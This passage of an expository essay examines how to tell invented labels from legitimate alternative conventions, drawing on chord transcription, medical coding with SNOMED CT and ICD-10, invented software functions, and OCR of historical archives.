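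The tests are therefore conservative, and even Δ must have failed them when somebody first wrote it. But a new label can pass if it follows an established rule. For example, the systematic name of a newly made chemical compound passes because chemists already use the rule that produces it.

### Chords that match, differ or fail

German musicians use the letter H for the note that English speakers call B, and the letter B for B flat. A German "H7" is the same chord as an English "B7", with the notes B, D♯, F♯ and A in English notation. The German label passes all four tests.

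A capo is a clamp that shortens all of a guitar's strings and so raises their pitch. With a capo at the second fret, a guitarist who plays the shape for C produces a D chord, but many guitar charts label it C. In *Four Timely Insights on Automatic Chord Estimation* (Humphrey and Bello, 2015), three of six amateur transcriptions of U2's "With or Without You" named chords relative to a capo. Every root in those three would have differed from the reference before Humphrey and Bello transposed them to the actual key. Afterwards, all three gave the same major and minor chords as most of the other versions.

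The notes C, E, G and A are harder to classify. A musician may call them C6 (C major with an added A) or Am7 (A minor with an added G). The two names are interchangeable if only the notes matter, but they give the chord different roots, the root being the note on which the harmony rests. When the root matters, choosing between the names is a judgement about the music, and it becomes a convention only if a group follows a rule such as "name the chord from its lowest note".

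Humphrey and Bello found a similar case in the Beatles' "I Saw Her Standing There". The standard reference has an A minor chord with C in the bass, while other experts wrote a plain C major chord. One of the two computer systems in the study gave C6, which contains every note in both human answers but matches neither label.

In Nirvana's "All Apologies", one expert labelled the whole verse C♯ and another labelled it C♯7. The chords differ by one note, which a cello plays only some of the time. Humphrey and Bello consider both labels correct in some sense, since C♯ describes the verse as a whole and C♯7 reflects the notes that sound in parts of it. A reader can turn C♯7 into C♯ by dropping a note, but would have to listen to the song to turn C♯ into C♯7. The labels therefore fail the translation test even though neither is an error, so a departure from the reference can be legitimate without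 being a difference of convention.

A label is an error in any system when it adds notes that are neither played nor implied by any rule that a group of musicians follows. For example, F♯7 consists of F♯, A♯, C♯ and E, so someone who uses it for C, E, G and A has named three notes that are not there. An unplayed note doesn't always make a label wrong, because listeners can hear notes that nobody plays. Rock guitarists often play "power chords", which have only a root and a fifth, and Koops and colleagues (2019) explain that distortion can add an overtone that sounds like the missing major third. In Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", the guitar alternates between two notes above the root, and musicians who know the blues commonly hear full major chords. In both cases, one can state where the extra note comes from.

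### How far musicians agree

Chord labels are a useful test of these distinctions because several teams have measured how often trained musicians agree. *Understanding Effects of Subjectivity in Measuring Chord Estimation Accuracy* (Ni, McVicar and colleagues, 2013) compared the labels five musicians gave to the same 20 songs by the Beatles and Queen. *DECIBEL* (Odekerken, Koops and Volk, 2020) reports a 10% discrepancy between the musicians' labels. Part of this reflects skill, since one of the five was an amateur who used only major and minor chords.

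The four professionals in the 2019 study agreed much less. On average, two of them gave the same root 76% of the time, but for some songs this fell as low as 0.5%. When the comparison also included sevenths and bass notes, average agreement was 54%. Only 56 of the 290 labels they used were common to all four.

*From Discord to Harmony* (Poltronieri, Serra and Rocamora, 2025) reports that root agreement ranges from 76% to 92% across studies. The higher figure comes from Trevor de Clercq and David Temperley (2011) and refers to the root's position relative to the key. Their agreement on the root itself was 94.4%. They were labelling songs for their own study, and they compared their labels and corrected what they considered errors. Koops and colleagues, by contrast, told their musicians to transcribe each song in the way that best suited their instrument. In "Super Freak", the guitarists tended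 to follow the guitar part and the pianists the piano part. Much of the gap between 76% and 94% may therefore come from the instructions rather than from differences in what the musicians heard.

Poltronieri and colleagues also asked whether musicians' differences were random. They created an artificial version of the 50 songs from the 2019 study, with the same vocabulary of labels but random chord sequences, and measured the proportion of notes that two labels share in each version. For chords with up to four notes, the average was 0.786 for the real labels and 0.253 for the random ones. These averages include moments when the labels matched exactly, which made up 57.2% of the real data and 12.1% of the random data. If exact matches count as 1, the labels that differed shared about (0.786 − 0.572)/(1 − 0.572) = 50% of their notes in the real data and 15% in the random data.

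The musicians' labels are thus harmonically related even when they differ, but this doesn't show that the differences are legitimate. A musician who mishears a chord will probably choose a similar one, and labels from musicians who agree only on a song's key will share more notes than random sequences do. Looser measures also make more differences look reasonable. *Explaining harmonic inter-annotator disagreement using Hugo Riemann's theory of 'harmonic function'* treats chords as similar if they play the same role in the key. This accounts for 82% of the dataset, while comparing notes alone accounts for 66%. Some of that gain may reflect a better theory of harmony, but a broader definition of similarity would explain more cases anyway.

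### The ceiling on accuracy scores

In a 2017 competition, the best chord-recognition systems scored 86% against one expert's labels on one collection of pop songs. It is unclear what that score means if experts agree with each other on only 76% of chord roots. Koops and colleagues (2019) call the agreement between experts a "subjectivity ceiling" and conclude that systems scoring about ten points above it have learned the habits of particular annotators.

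A system can agree with an expert more often than experts agree with each other, even if it hasn't learned any expert's habits. Suppose there are two possible labels at each moment, and each expert independently chooses the more common one 80% of the time. Two experts will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A system that always gives the more common label will match any one expert 80% of the time.

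The competition's reference labels for pop songs were a consensus of two experts. The four professionals matched this consensus on 77% of roots, almost the same as their 76% agreement with one another. If the consensus reflected a view that experts share, they would probably have matched it more often than they matched each other. It seems closer to one additional opinion, and a system that matches it 86% of the time has probably learned some of its peculiarities.

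Koops, de Haas and colleagues (2017), in *Chord Label Personalization through Deep Learning of Integrated Harmonic Interval-based Representations*, tried to give each annotator chord labels from that person's own vocabulary. They used the 20 songs from Ni and colleagues. The five musicians had used 161 labels between them, not counting differences in bass notes, and all five shared only 21 of them.

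The method breaks each label into a root, a kind of third and a kind of seventh, and averages these parts across the annotators. Suppose that four annotators label a moment Gmaj7, G, Gmaj7 and G minor with a major seventh. All four chose the root G, which gets a value of 1. A major third gets 0.75 because three labels contain one, and a minor third gets 0.25. A major seventh gets 0.75, and no seventh gets 0.25. Koops and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these averages from the recording. To choose a label for one annotator, the program multiplies the values of the parts of each label in that person's vocabulary:

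Gmaj7: 1 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56

G: 1 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

An annotator who uses Gmaj7 would receive that label, and one who knows only major and minor chords would receive G.

Averaged over several measures, the personalised labels matched the annotators' labels 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the same kind of network trained on one standard reference. The second network matched the roots in its own reference 86% of the time but those chosen by the five musicians only 60% to 67% of the time, which supports the idea that it had learned one annotator's point of view. All the scores are probably higher than they would be on new music, because training and testing used short frames from the same 20 songs. Learning an annotator's vocabulary also doesn't show that the annotator uses it correctly, since a network trained on careless labels would learn the mistakes along with the conventions.

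In *SERENADE* (Koops, Micchi and colleagues, 2023), a person labels a few moments and the model revises the rest to fit. A user could do this to show which kind of label they want, although the experiments used existing reference labels instead of a live user.

### Mixed conventions

A set of outputs can also go wrong through mixed conventions, where each output is acceptable under some convention but they are not all acceptable under the same one. Suppose a model transcribes a song in which the chord B, D♯, F♯, A occurs ten times, and writes it as H7 six times and as B7 four times. H7 is correct under the German convention and B7 under the English one. But a German pianist who reads the chart will play B flat, D, F and A flat at every B7, and an English pianist may not know what to do with H7. The model has invented nothing, but the chart as a whole follows no legitimate convention. It fails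 the test of consistency because, in Lewis's terms, nobody can follow R and R′ at once.

Models are prone to mixing conventions because their training data come from many groups of experts. If half the examples used each sign and a model chose independently for each chord, ten chords would all get the same sign only about 1 time in 500 (2 × 0.5¹⁰). Language models are usually more consistent than that because each new word depends on the text before it, including the signs already used. That helps less when a user submits each item separately, as people often do when they label a large collection.

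Grading each answer separately will not reveal the problem. A tolerant grader that accepts any known convention would give the chart above ten out of ten. To detect mixing, an evaluator can compare two scores:

item score = average over items of (1 if the label is correct under any convention, otherwise 0)

set score = the highest share of labels that are correct under any single convention

The chart's item score is 100%, but its set score is 60%, because the German convention fits six of the ten labels and the English convention fits four. The 40-point gap measures how much the chart mixes the two conventions. Humphrey and Bello's results for "I Saw Her Standing There" show why both scores are useful. One system matched the standard reference for only 28% of the song, but matched at least one of four human annotators for 89.1% of it. The higher figure shows that most of the system's labels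 had some expert support, but not that it followed any one expert throughout.

The harm from mixing conventions depends on what the labels are for. A chart that alternates between Δ and "maj7" looks untidy, but a pianist who knows both signs will play it correctly. If a model labels some national teams as locations and others as organisations, each label may follow the old or the new guidelines for news text, but a count of the organisations will match neither set. A medical file that combines codes from two national code sets causes a similar problem.

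A legitimate convention can combine elements from two traditions. A publisher might print German note names with American chord signs in every book, and musicians who use those books would learn to expect the combination. It would then pass all four tests. An evaluator can't tell from a single H7 whether it reflects such a house style or an inconsistent mixture, and needs enough labels from the same source to check whether one rule predicts them all.

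## Can an official list of valid labels settle the matter?

Musicians have no official list of chord symbols, but some fields publish complete lists of their labels. Hospitals record diagnoses with codes from official vocabularies, and programming languages have public catalogues of packages. An evaluator with such a list can look up a model's answer and call it an invention if it is missing. However, a missing label may come from an older edition of the list or from another country's version, and a label on the list may still be wrong for the patient.

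*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary whose codes are unusually easy to check.

### How a SNOMED CT code is built

SNOMED CT gives a number to each disease, finding, procedure or body part that a clinician might want to record. Pneumonia, for example, is 233604007. The US Edition of March 2025 had 378,285 active concepts, most of them from the International Edition, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025). SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* explains that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from its number. A model therefore has to have learned the code for pneumonia, because it can't derive the code from a rule as it could a chemical name.

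The number shows where a code comes from. The two digits before the final one are 00 for a concept that originated in the International Edition and 10 for one that originated in an extension. An extension is a supplement maintained by a country, health service or company, and its codes also contain a seven-digit namespace that identifies the organisation. For example, 71441000119104 consists of the item number 7144, the namespace 1000119, the digits 10 and a final 4.

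The last digit is a check digit, which helps computers catch typing and copying errors. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* describes the method. A program goes through the number from right to left, replaces each digit with another according to its position, and uses a ten-by-ten table to combine the result with a running value. The final value must be 0. This catches any error in one digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. For any earlier digits, exactly one last digit gives 0 (after 23360400, it is 7), so a made-up code with a random last digit would pass the check one time in ten.

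### How often the models gave codes that do not exist

Born and colleagues used a collection of 272 hospital discharge summaries, the reports that doctors write when a patient leaves. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have newer successors. Each model worked in four set-ups:

- It read a summary, found the medical phrases, and gave each phrase's exact position and code.
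- It did the same but quoted each phrase instead of giving its position.
- It received the phrases and only had to supply the codes.
- It chose each code from five candidates that a search program had retrieved.

A code counted as hallucinated if it was not in the March 2025 US Edition. Born and colleagues report the hallucination rate both as a share of all codes and as a share of distinct codes, but their summaries of the results don't clearly distinguish the two. Suppose a model writes 100 codes, of which 85 are repeated uses of 15 real codes and 15 are invented codes that each appear once. Invented codes then make up 15% of all its codes but 50% of its distinct codes (15 of 30). The table gives the share of all codes first and the share of distinct codes second.

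| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases with positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Quoted phrases | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Choice from retrieved codes | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, 11% to 19% of all codes the models produced did not exist. This figure matters to a hospital because it is the share of entries in its records that would contain a meaningless number. The paper's headline range of 20% to 55% counts each distinct code once. It is higher because the models repeated real codes often and most invented ones rarely. Rarity is still a poor test of whether a code is invented, since many real codes also appeared only once.

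All three models invented codes more often when they were given the phrases than when they chose which phrases to quote. A model that chooses for itself can leave out phrases it cannot code. The prompt with supplied phrases required a code for every phrase, with no option to abstain. In the set-up with positions, the models could write nine zeros when they were uncertain, but their rates of invention were not consistently lower.

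Abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and MCHC, caused many of the inventions, although SNOMED CT has codes for them. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invention was only −0.04, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. Training data may still matter, because Born and colleagues estimated frequency from 100,000 discharge summaries, in which doctors write words rather than SNOMED CT numbers. A disease can be common in hospitals while its number is rare in the text a model learned from.

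### From malformed numbers to real codes

A code that is absent from the list may have no basis, or it may follow someone else's convention. The clearest inventions are malformed codes, which could not be valid in any edition. Without retrieval, 19% to 54% of distinct codes were malformed. According to the paper's conclusion, about a third of the erroneous codes were malformed, but its tables imply that 96% to 99% of the non-existent ones were. In most set-ups, nearly all the malformed codes had a wrong check digit. The models had usually learned the visible pattern, including the two digits before the last, but not how to calculate the check digit. A person who types such a code has probably miscopied a real one. These models had no code to copy, so the code is an invention, even if it began as a half-remembered real one.

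An evaluator needs a complete and current list to establish that a well-formed code is unassigned and therefore invented. Only about 1% to 4% of the distinct non-existent codes were well formed, whereas 10% would pass the check if their final digits were random. One possible reason is that the models often got a real code almost right, since a number with one wrong digit always fails the check. Another is that some invented numbers happened to belong to real concepts. Item numbers of up to six digits allow for about a million international concepts, and the International Edition has about 371,000 active ones, though some have longer numbers. An invented number that passes the check therefore has a fair chance of belonging to an unrelated concept, in which case searching the list will not show that it was invented.

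The date of the list matters little here. According to the National Library of Medicine's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* (2026), new US releases come out every March and September, so a code added after March 2025 would have counted as hallucinated. But malformed codes can't become valid later, so the date could affect only well-formed codes missing from the list, which made up at most 1.3% of distinct codes in any set-up.

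Retired codes were once valid, so they are not inventions. They accounted for 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes generated without retrieval, not counting the non-existent ones. According to SNOMED International's *Mapping and migration from SNOMED 3.x to SNOMED CT*, a retired code is never given to another concept, so a reader can still find out what it meant. A model that uses one is following an earlier edition's convention. Born and colleagues point out that codes may appear in training data with no sign of their edition. They also didn't name an edition when they prompted the models for SNOMED CT codes. If they had specified the current US Edition, a retired code would clearly have been an error.

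Codes from another country's or company's extension also follow a convention. Depending on the set-up, GPT-5.2 used codes from five to eight extensions, Opus from two to seven and Sonnet from five to ten. The organisations that created these codes use them and define what they mean, and Born and colleagues agree that the codes are not incorrect in themselves. The problem is combining several extensions in one set of records, which mixes conventions. Even Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial service that only outputs existing codes, mixed codes from 14 extensions. The language models also invented codes in about a dozen namespaces that belong to nobody. One was 3000119, which differs by one digit from 1000119, the namespace of the American health-care company Kaiser Permanente.

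A code with a foreign namespace may still be on the national list. SNOMED International's *Promotion and Demotion* explains that a code keeps its original number when the International Edition adopts it from an extension. In an online discussion titled *SNOMED Extensions*, Kavanagh (2019) asked about two unfamiliar numbers in British health data. One was 71441000119104, which has Kaiser's namespace but was in the International Edition. Some of the extension codes that Born and colleagues found may likewise have been on the US list.

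The other number, 1572871000006117, was missing from Kavanagh's terminology server. Other participants worked out from its digits that it came from a private extension owned by a medical software company, and that it identified a description instead of a concept. An evaluator who had only the official lists might well have judged it invented.

GPT-5.2 sometimes used a different vocabulary from the one requested. The prompt asked for SNOMED CT codes, but for MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, the model gave 787-2. That code is correct in LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other measurements, so the model used a genuine convention but failed to follow the instruction. It also gave MCV the LOINC code 33728-7, which refers to the largest dimension of a tumour and would have been wrong even if the prompt had asked for LOINC.

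The largest group of mismatches were real SNOMED CT codes for a different concept from the one in the reference. When the models received the phrases, 45.3% of the codes from Opus matched the reference, 13.6% did not exist, and the remaining 41% were real codes that did not match. The share of real codes that did not match was 42% for Sonnet and 56% for GPT-5.2.

Some of these mismatches are not errors, partly because of how Born and colleagues made their reference. They work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to re-annotate the summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then removed 13% of the links the system had added, including some valid ones. The original annotators had labelled one creatinine result "Creatinine measurement", but its label in the new reference is "Creatinine measurement, serum". A model that gave the original, more general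 label would now be marked wrong.

Born and colleagues acknowledge that the new reference favours their own system, which matched it for 88% of the supplied phrases. This bias makes their accuracy comparisons hard to trust, but it matters much less for the rates of non-existent codes, which depend on the official list, not the reference.

They also tried a score that gives partial credit for concepts with similar meanings. When Opus was supplied with the phrases, partial credit raised its score from 12% to 40%. Many of its mismatches were therefore probably close in meaning, though a close match can still be a serious mistake.

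### Choosing from the list

If a model can only choose codes from the list, it can't invent any. In the retrieval set-up, the model extracted the medical phrases from a summary. A search program then compared each phrase with the official concept names and gave the model the five closest matches to choose from. GPT-5.2 gave no non-existent codes, and each Claude model gave just one.

Recall, the share of the reference annotations that a system recovers, was 23% to 25% with retrieval, compared with 32% to 55% when the models quoted phrases and supplied the codes themselves. The size of this drop is uncertain because GPT-5.2's recall was 45% when it had to find the phrases itself, yet it coded only 30% of supplied phrases correctly. The recall figures without retrieval may therefore partly reflect finding the phrase, whether or not the code was right. The score for overlap between the labelled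 text and the reference improved with retrieval for all three models but stayed below 15%.

Retrieval worked much better in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), which tested 33 models on choosing codes for 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. The codes came from ICPC-2, a primary care classification with only about 1,300 categories. Most models returned valid codes, and 28 of them achieved an F1 score above 0.8. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Much of this performance came from the search engine, whose first result alone scored 0.804, compared with 0.874 for the best model.

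De Almeida and colleagues searched a collection of 73,563 expressions that included acronyms and everyday terms, whereas Born and colleagues searched only formal concept names. This may explain why abbreviations like MCHC are a problem for retrieval, although the two studies also differ in many other ways. If the search misses the right code, the model can only choose a wrong one or none. Retrieval can thus replace an invented code, which a computer can detect, with a real code for the wrong concept, which is harder to notice.

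### Real diagnoses for the wrong patient

Many hospitals use the International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision (ICD-10), for billing and statistics. Unlike SNOMED CT numbers, its codes reflect a hierarchy. In the American version, M25.561 means pain in the right knee and M25.562 pain in the left knee. A model that has learned the system can build a convincing code from familiar parts, and ICD-10 has no check digit to help detect the invention. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) gives the example of Z99.999W, which has the proper format but matches no code. In that study, only 3 of 25 attempts produced fully correct codes.

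Yu (2025), in *Hybrid-Code v2*, separates codes that do not exist from existing codes that the patient's record does not support. In tests on 5,000 cases, the neural systems used for comparison produced codes that did not exist 6% to 18% of the time. The rate for GPT-4, since superseded, was 9% even with randomness set to zero. Yu, who works for a health-care software company, built a system that checks every proposed code against a list, which reduced the rate to zero. Its precision was 88% or 92% (the paper gives both figures), so about a tenth of its codes were wrong although all of them existed. The list also contained only 1,500 of roughly 78,000 codes. A filter like this will reject a correct code for an uncommon disease if the list omits it, just as it rejects an invented code such as Z99.999W.

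*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of error that remain after such a filter, found with older models on records of outpatient visits. One model gave the code for pain in the right knee to a patient with pain in the left. In another case, a model misread an ordinary haemoglobin result as haemoglobin A1c, a test for diabetes, and gave the patient a diabetes code. That code is on the list, but its use was an invention because nothing in the record supported the diagnosis.

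In other cases the code was true of the patient but broke a coding convention. One model added R26.2, difficulty walking, for a patient whose difficulty came from a displaced spinal disc that already had a code. Coders are not supposed to list a symptom separately once they have coded its cause. A related rule makes some official codes unusable for billing. American billing requires a more specific code than M62.83, muscle spasm, such as M62.830 for a muscle spasm of the back. An evaluator who looks up either R26.2 or M62.83 will find it on the official list.

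Yuan and colleagues also measured how many answers were nearly right. For one version of Claude, the F1 score rose from 43.0% to 53.8% when they accepted codes that agreed with the reference up to two levels above the most specific one. But codes that are close in the hierarchy can have opposite meanings. For example, I11.0 is hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and I11.9 is the same disease without it. Accepting either code in place of the other would hide a clinically important error.

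An official list can help with these errors because it contains descriptions as well as codes. Yuan and colleagues had a program collect the codes closest to a model's answer, then asked a model to choose the one that best fitted the record. This method can't find the correct code if it isn't among those collected. In a test where the correct code was always included alongside its closest relatives, the model chose correctly 88.3% of the time when it saw only the descriptions and 82.5% when it saw only the codes. The procedure corrected the knee error. In complete coding runs, however, it raised one model's F1 score from 41.6% to 47.2%, while a stronger model's score barely changed, from 55.6% to 55.5%.

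### Invented functions in real packages

In software, a model may call an invented function in a real package, as with `pandas.read_jsonl`. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives the example of `Jose.JWS.sign`, which does not exist in the real package `jose`. MiniMax-M3, a recent open model, invented `CompletableFuture.delayedRun` in Java's standard library. Searching for the package name would not catch any of these errors, so an evaluator also needs a list of each package's functions.

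Such lists exist, but someone has to choose the right one. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) checks generated code for Android phones against the official specification instead of the source code, because the source contains real but hidden functions that outside programmers are not supposed to use. Its list also records what kind of input each function takes, so the checker can detect when code gives a real function the wrong kind of input.

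Sometimes the software itself is misleading about what exists. PyAether, a library for chip-design scripts, exposes names that have no working function. According to *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026), a program with an invented call can therefore pass the model's own test and fail later. The paper's solution, a checker based on the library's documentation, raised no false alarms on 158 correct programs.

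Checking function names without running the program is harder than looking up a code, because the checker must work out what kind of object a function is called on before it can consult the right list. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested such checkers on Python code from six older models. Between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used library features that do not exist, and the checkers caught 14% to 85% of these, depending on the model and the test set. When a checker flagged a feature as nonexistent, it was almost always right. The checkers missed some cases that no tool of this kind could plausibly catch.

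Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open models 270 impossible requests, such as to use a package that does not exist, and judged 54% of the responses to be hallucinations. The rate was only 5% on 91 similar requests that could be met, so the higher figure is a poor guide to ordinary programming. In 47% of the hallucinations, the code referred to something that did not exist. In another 43%, the code used only real packages and functions and could run, but the comments or explanation made a false claim about what it did, which a search of the catalogue would not detect.

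An invented name can also match a real one by chance. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a package called `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files. A package of that name exists, but it is a machine-learning tool from 2015. Dasu and colleagues also warn that attackers can register names that models tend to invent and attach harmful code to them. The name would then be in the catalogue, so an answer that had previously failed the check would pass.

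### What a list can prove

If a label is missing from a complete list, it is not valid under that list as of the list's date. To show that the model invented it, an evaluator also has to rule out older editions, extensions and related vocabularies. A malformed SNOMED CT number is an exception, because its digits alone show that no edition could contain it. Finding a label on the list shows only that the label exists, and perhaps what it means. The label may still not fit the item, and the model may have produced it by chance.

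When the models in the SNOMED CT study received the phrases, non-existent codes made up only 20% to 32% of their mismatches with the reference. The rest were real codes, including wrong diagnoses and legitimate choices like the more general code for creatinine. To tell these apart, someone has to read the patient's record and know which rules the coders followed.

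## What can be checked when no list of valid answers exists?

For some tasks, nobody can list the valid answers in advance. A manuscript page can contain any words, and biologists keep describing kinds of cell that have no agreed name. An evaluator can still check an output against the evidence the expert used, such as the manuscript page or measurements of gene activity. This takes time, and the usual scores are a poor guide to which mismatches are worth checking.

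### Two ways to transcribe a page

A diplomatic transcription records what is on the page, including abbreviations, old spellings and the writer's mistakes. A normalised transcription expands the abbreviations and regularises the spelling, which makes the text easier to read and search. Medieval scribes often shortened the Latin word "dominus" (lord) to "dñs", with a stroke over the n to mark the missing letters. A diplomatic transcription keeps "dñs", while a normalised one has "dominus".

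Transcribers can also normalise a text only partly. In *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026), Clérice, Bawden and colleagues distinguish three levels of transcription. A graphetic transcription keeps every variant shape of a letter. A graphemic one merges the variants but keeps the abbreviations, and a normalised one merges the variants and expands the abbreviations.

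The choice depends on what readers need. A historian of spelling needs the original forms, but someone searching old newspapers for a word prefers predictable spelling. For that reason, the *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) favoured correct word forms over exact reproduction of the page.

Keeping a scribe's abbreviations and expanding them are both conventions, but it is easier to convert the first kind of transcription into the second than the reverse. A reader who knows Latin can expand "dñs" to "dominus", but nobody can tell from "dominus" alone whether the scribe abbreviated it.

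### What the character error rate counts

Evaluators usually score transcriptions by the character error rate (CER). A program finds the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other and divides it by the length of the reference:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and N is the number of characters in the reference. The word error rate is calculated the same way, but with words instead of characters.

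Suppose the reference has "dñs" and a model correctly expands this common abbreviation to "dominus". The d and the s match, but the ñ becomes five letters, which takes one substitution and four insertions. That is 5 edits on 3 characters, a character error rate (CER) of 167%. If another model writes "Marta" where the page has "Maria", it names a different person, but the CER is only 20% because one of 5 characters changed.

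Even over a full page, expanding abbreviations can raise the character error rate (CER) far more than changing a name. On a page of 2,000 characters where "dñs" occurs 20 times, expanding every instance adds 100 edits, which raises CER by 5 percentage points. Reading "Maria" as "Marta" once raises it by 0.05 points. An archivist who chose between the two models by CER would pick the one that changes the name.

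Even the way a computer stores the text affects the score, because ñ can be one character or an n followed by a separate stroke. In the second case, "dñs" has four characters and the expansion needs four edits, so the CER falls to 100% although the page and the transcription look no different.

How low a CER needs to be depends on the task. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) examined four scholarly tasks that use Greek papyri and found that one still works at a CER of 20%, while another needs 3%.

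### Invented text in a Uruguayan archive

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) looked for the errors that this score hides. They used 175 pages, mostly typewritten and all scanned from microfilm, from an archive of the Uruguayan military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Such archives help investigators identify victims of state violence, so a wrong name can do harm.

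The study tested four conventional text-recognition programs and 13 vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Privacy rules required every system to run on local computers, so the results do not cover the leading commercial models. Where a system accepted free instructions, the prompt asked for a diplomatic transcription that preserved spelling and abbreviations, invented nothing, and used "[ilegible]" for text the model could not read.

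The open model Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had the lowest median character error rate (CER), at 1.72%. The best conventional program, DocTR, had a median of 5.74%. But DocTR had a lower mean CER than Qwen, at 10.23% compared with 11.17%. Several vision-language models showed this pattern. They read most pages very well, but on some they skipped large parts of the text or got stuck repeating text.

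Gardella and colleagues define a hallucination as plausible text that lacks direct visual evidence in the image or contradicts it. Reading a damaged e as a c is an ordinary recognition error, while supplying a suitable word that is not on the page is a hallucination. Taken literally, the definition would also cover "dominus" for "dñs", because four of its letters appear nowhere on the page. This matters little in their study because the prompt forbade expanding abbreviations and they treat corrected spelling as a separate kind of failure. But for a client who wants normalised text, the stroke over the n is the visual evidence for the missing letters.

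Gardella and colleagues compared the transcriptions with the images and found several kinds of invention. In one area too damaged to read, most of the models they show wrote plausible words instead of the requested mark. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from what the models had learned about language and not from the page. In lists of names, models added people who were not there, even where the text was clear. Elsewhere they replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the original was legible.

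The models also mixed conventions. Qwen corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept the misspelling "permamentes", so a historian could not tell whether a given spelling came from the typist.

Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but do not count them, so their study does not show how often they happen. A follow-up study, *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026), comes closer to a count. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues marked 5,209 mentions of people, places, organisations, dates and identifying numbers on the same pages, then measured what share of them each system reproduced exactly.

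Qwen 3.6 reproduced 85% without reasoning but only 68% with it, even though its median CER was lower with reasoning. Surya had the lowest CER over all the text (8.2%) but reproduced 67%, while Chandra reproduced 73% despite a CER of 14.6%. People's names were especially hard. Qwen without reasoning got 85% of them exactly right, and no other system got more than 59%.

Mariño and colleagues also tried accepting matches with a few wrong characters. With two errors allowed, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth, largely because it often missed Spanish accents and the letter ñ. But this tolerance would also accept "Marta" as a reading of "Maria", since they differ by only one character. To ignore missing accents, an evaluator would do better to remove the accents from both texts and then require an exact match.

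Mariño and colleagues point out that neither version of the measure penalises additions. A system that correctly copied a list of 20 detainees and added five invented names would score 100%. To detect the additions, an evaluator would also have to measure precision, which here would be 20 of 25 names, or 80%.

### When normalisation produces inventions

Training a model to normalise can teach it to invent. In *Normalized vs Diplomatic Annotation*, Bottaioli, Tarride and colleagues (2025) worked with 201 handwritten Uruguayan birth certificates. They trained the same neural network twice on the same images, once with the civil registry's own records and once with diplomatic transcriptions, which took about ten hours to make.

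The registry often shortened parents' middle names, so that "Alberto Carlos Bustos" became "Alberto C. Bustos". The network trained on these records learned that parents have middle names. When a certificate showed a parent without one, it sometimes made one up.

| Field | CER, trained on registry records | CER, trained on diplomatic transcriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First parent's name | 10.7% | 2.8% |
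| Second parent's name | 15.8% | 7.2% |
| Child's name | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Year of enrolment | 0% | 3.3% |

The two versions did about equally well on the child's name, which the registry recorded in full. This supports the view that the shortening caused the trouble. The test set had only 20 certificates, though, and Bottaioli and colleagues do not report how many names the network invented. Some of the errors probably arose because the registry was inconsistent. It sometimes wrote "A. Carlos Bustos" instead, so even a perfect reader could not have predicted which form the records would contain.

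Normalisation did not harm years and dates, because the handwriting determines their standard form. The network could convert a date written in an unusual way to the usual form, but it could not infer a middle name that was missing from the page.

For medieval manuscripts, Clérice and colleagues propose using one program to produce a graphemic transcription and a second to expand the abbreviations. They cite earlier work in which a model doing both tasks at once wrote "diaconus" (deacon) where the sense required "diabolus" (devil). With two programs, an editor who finds such an error can look at the intermediate transcription. If it has the abbreviation "dia", the second program chose the wrong expansion, and the first may well have read the page correctly.

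To train the second program, they matched machine-read pages with published editions of the same works, which produced about 4.7 million pairs of passages. They tested it on 588 passages that a philologist had corrected (the abstract says 1,800). Its character error rate was 6.7%, compared with 65% for an earlier model and 140% for Llama 3 8B, a small general model that was given only instructions.

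The guidelines for this task also state when a program should leave an abbreviation unexpanded. In a medical text, "G. dixit" can safely become "Galenus dixit" (Galen said), because Galen was the standard authority. In a charter, the "S." in "S. Parisiensis" could be Stephanus, Severinus or someone else. Both names are real and fit the grammar, but choosing one would be an invention unless something else in the document identifies the person. The model sometimes broke this rule, for example by expanding "Io." to "Johannis" without enough context.

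The model also changed spellings that it was supposed to keep, tending to write the classical "ph" where medieval scribes wrote "f". It probably learned this from its training pairs, in which modern editors had often respelled the text. About half of the words in a typical Old French pair, and about a fifth in a typical Latin pair, differed from the manuscript without any sign of an abbreviation.

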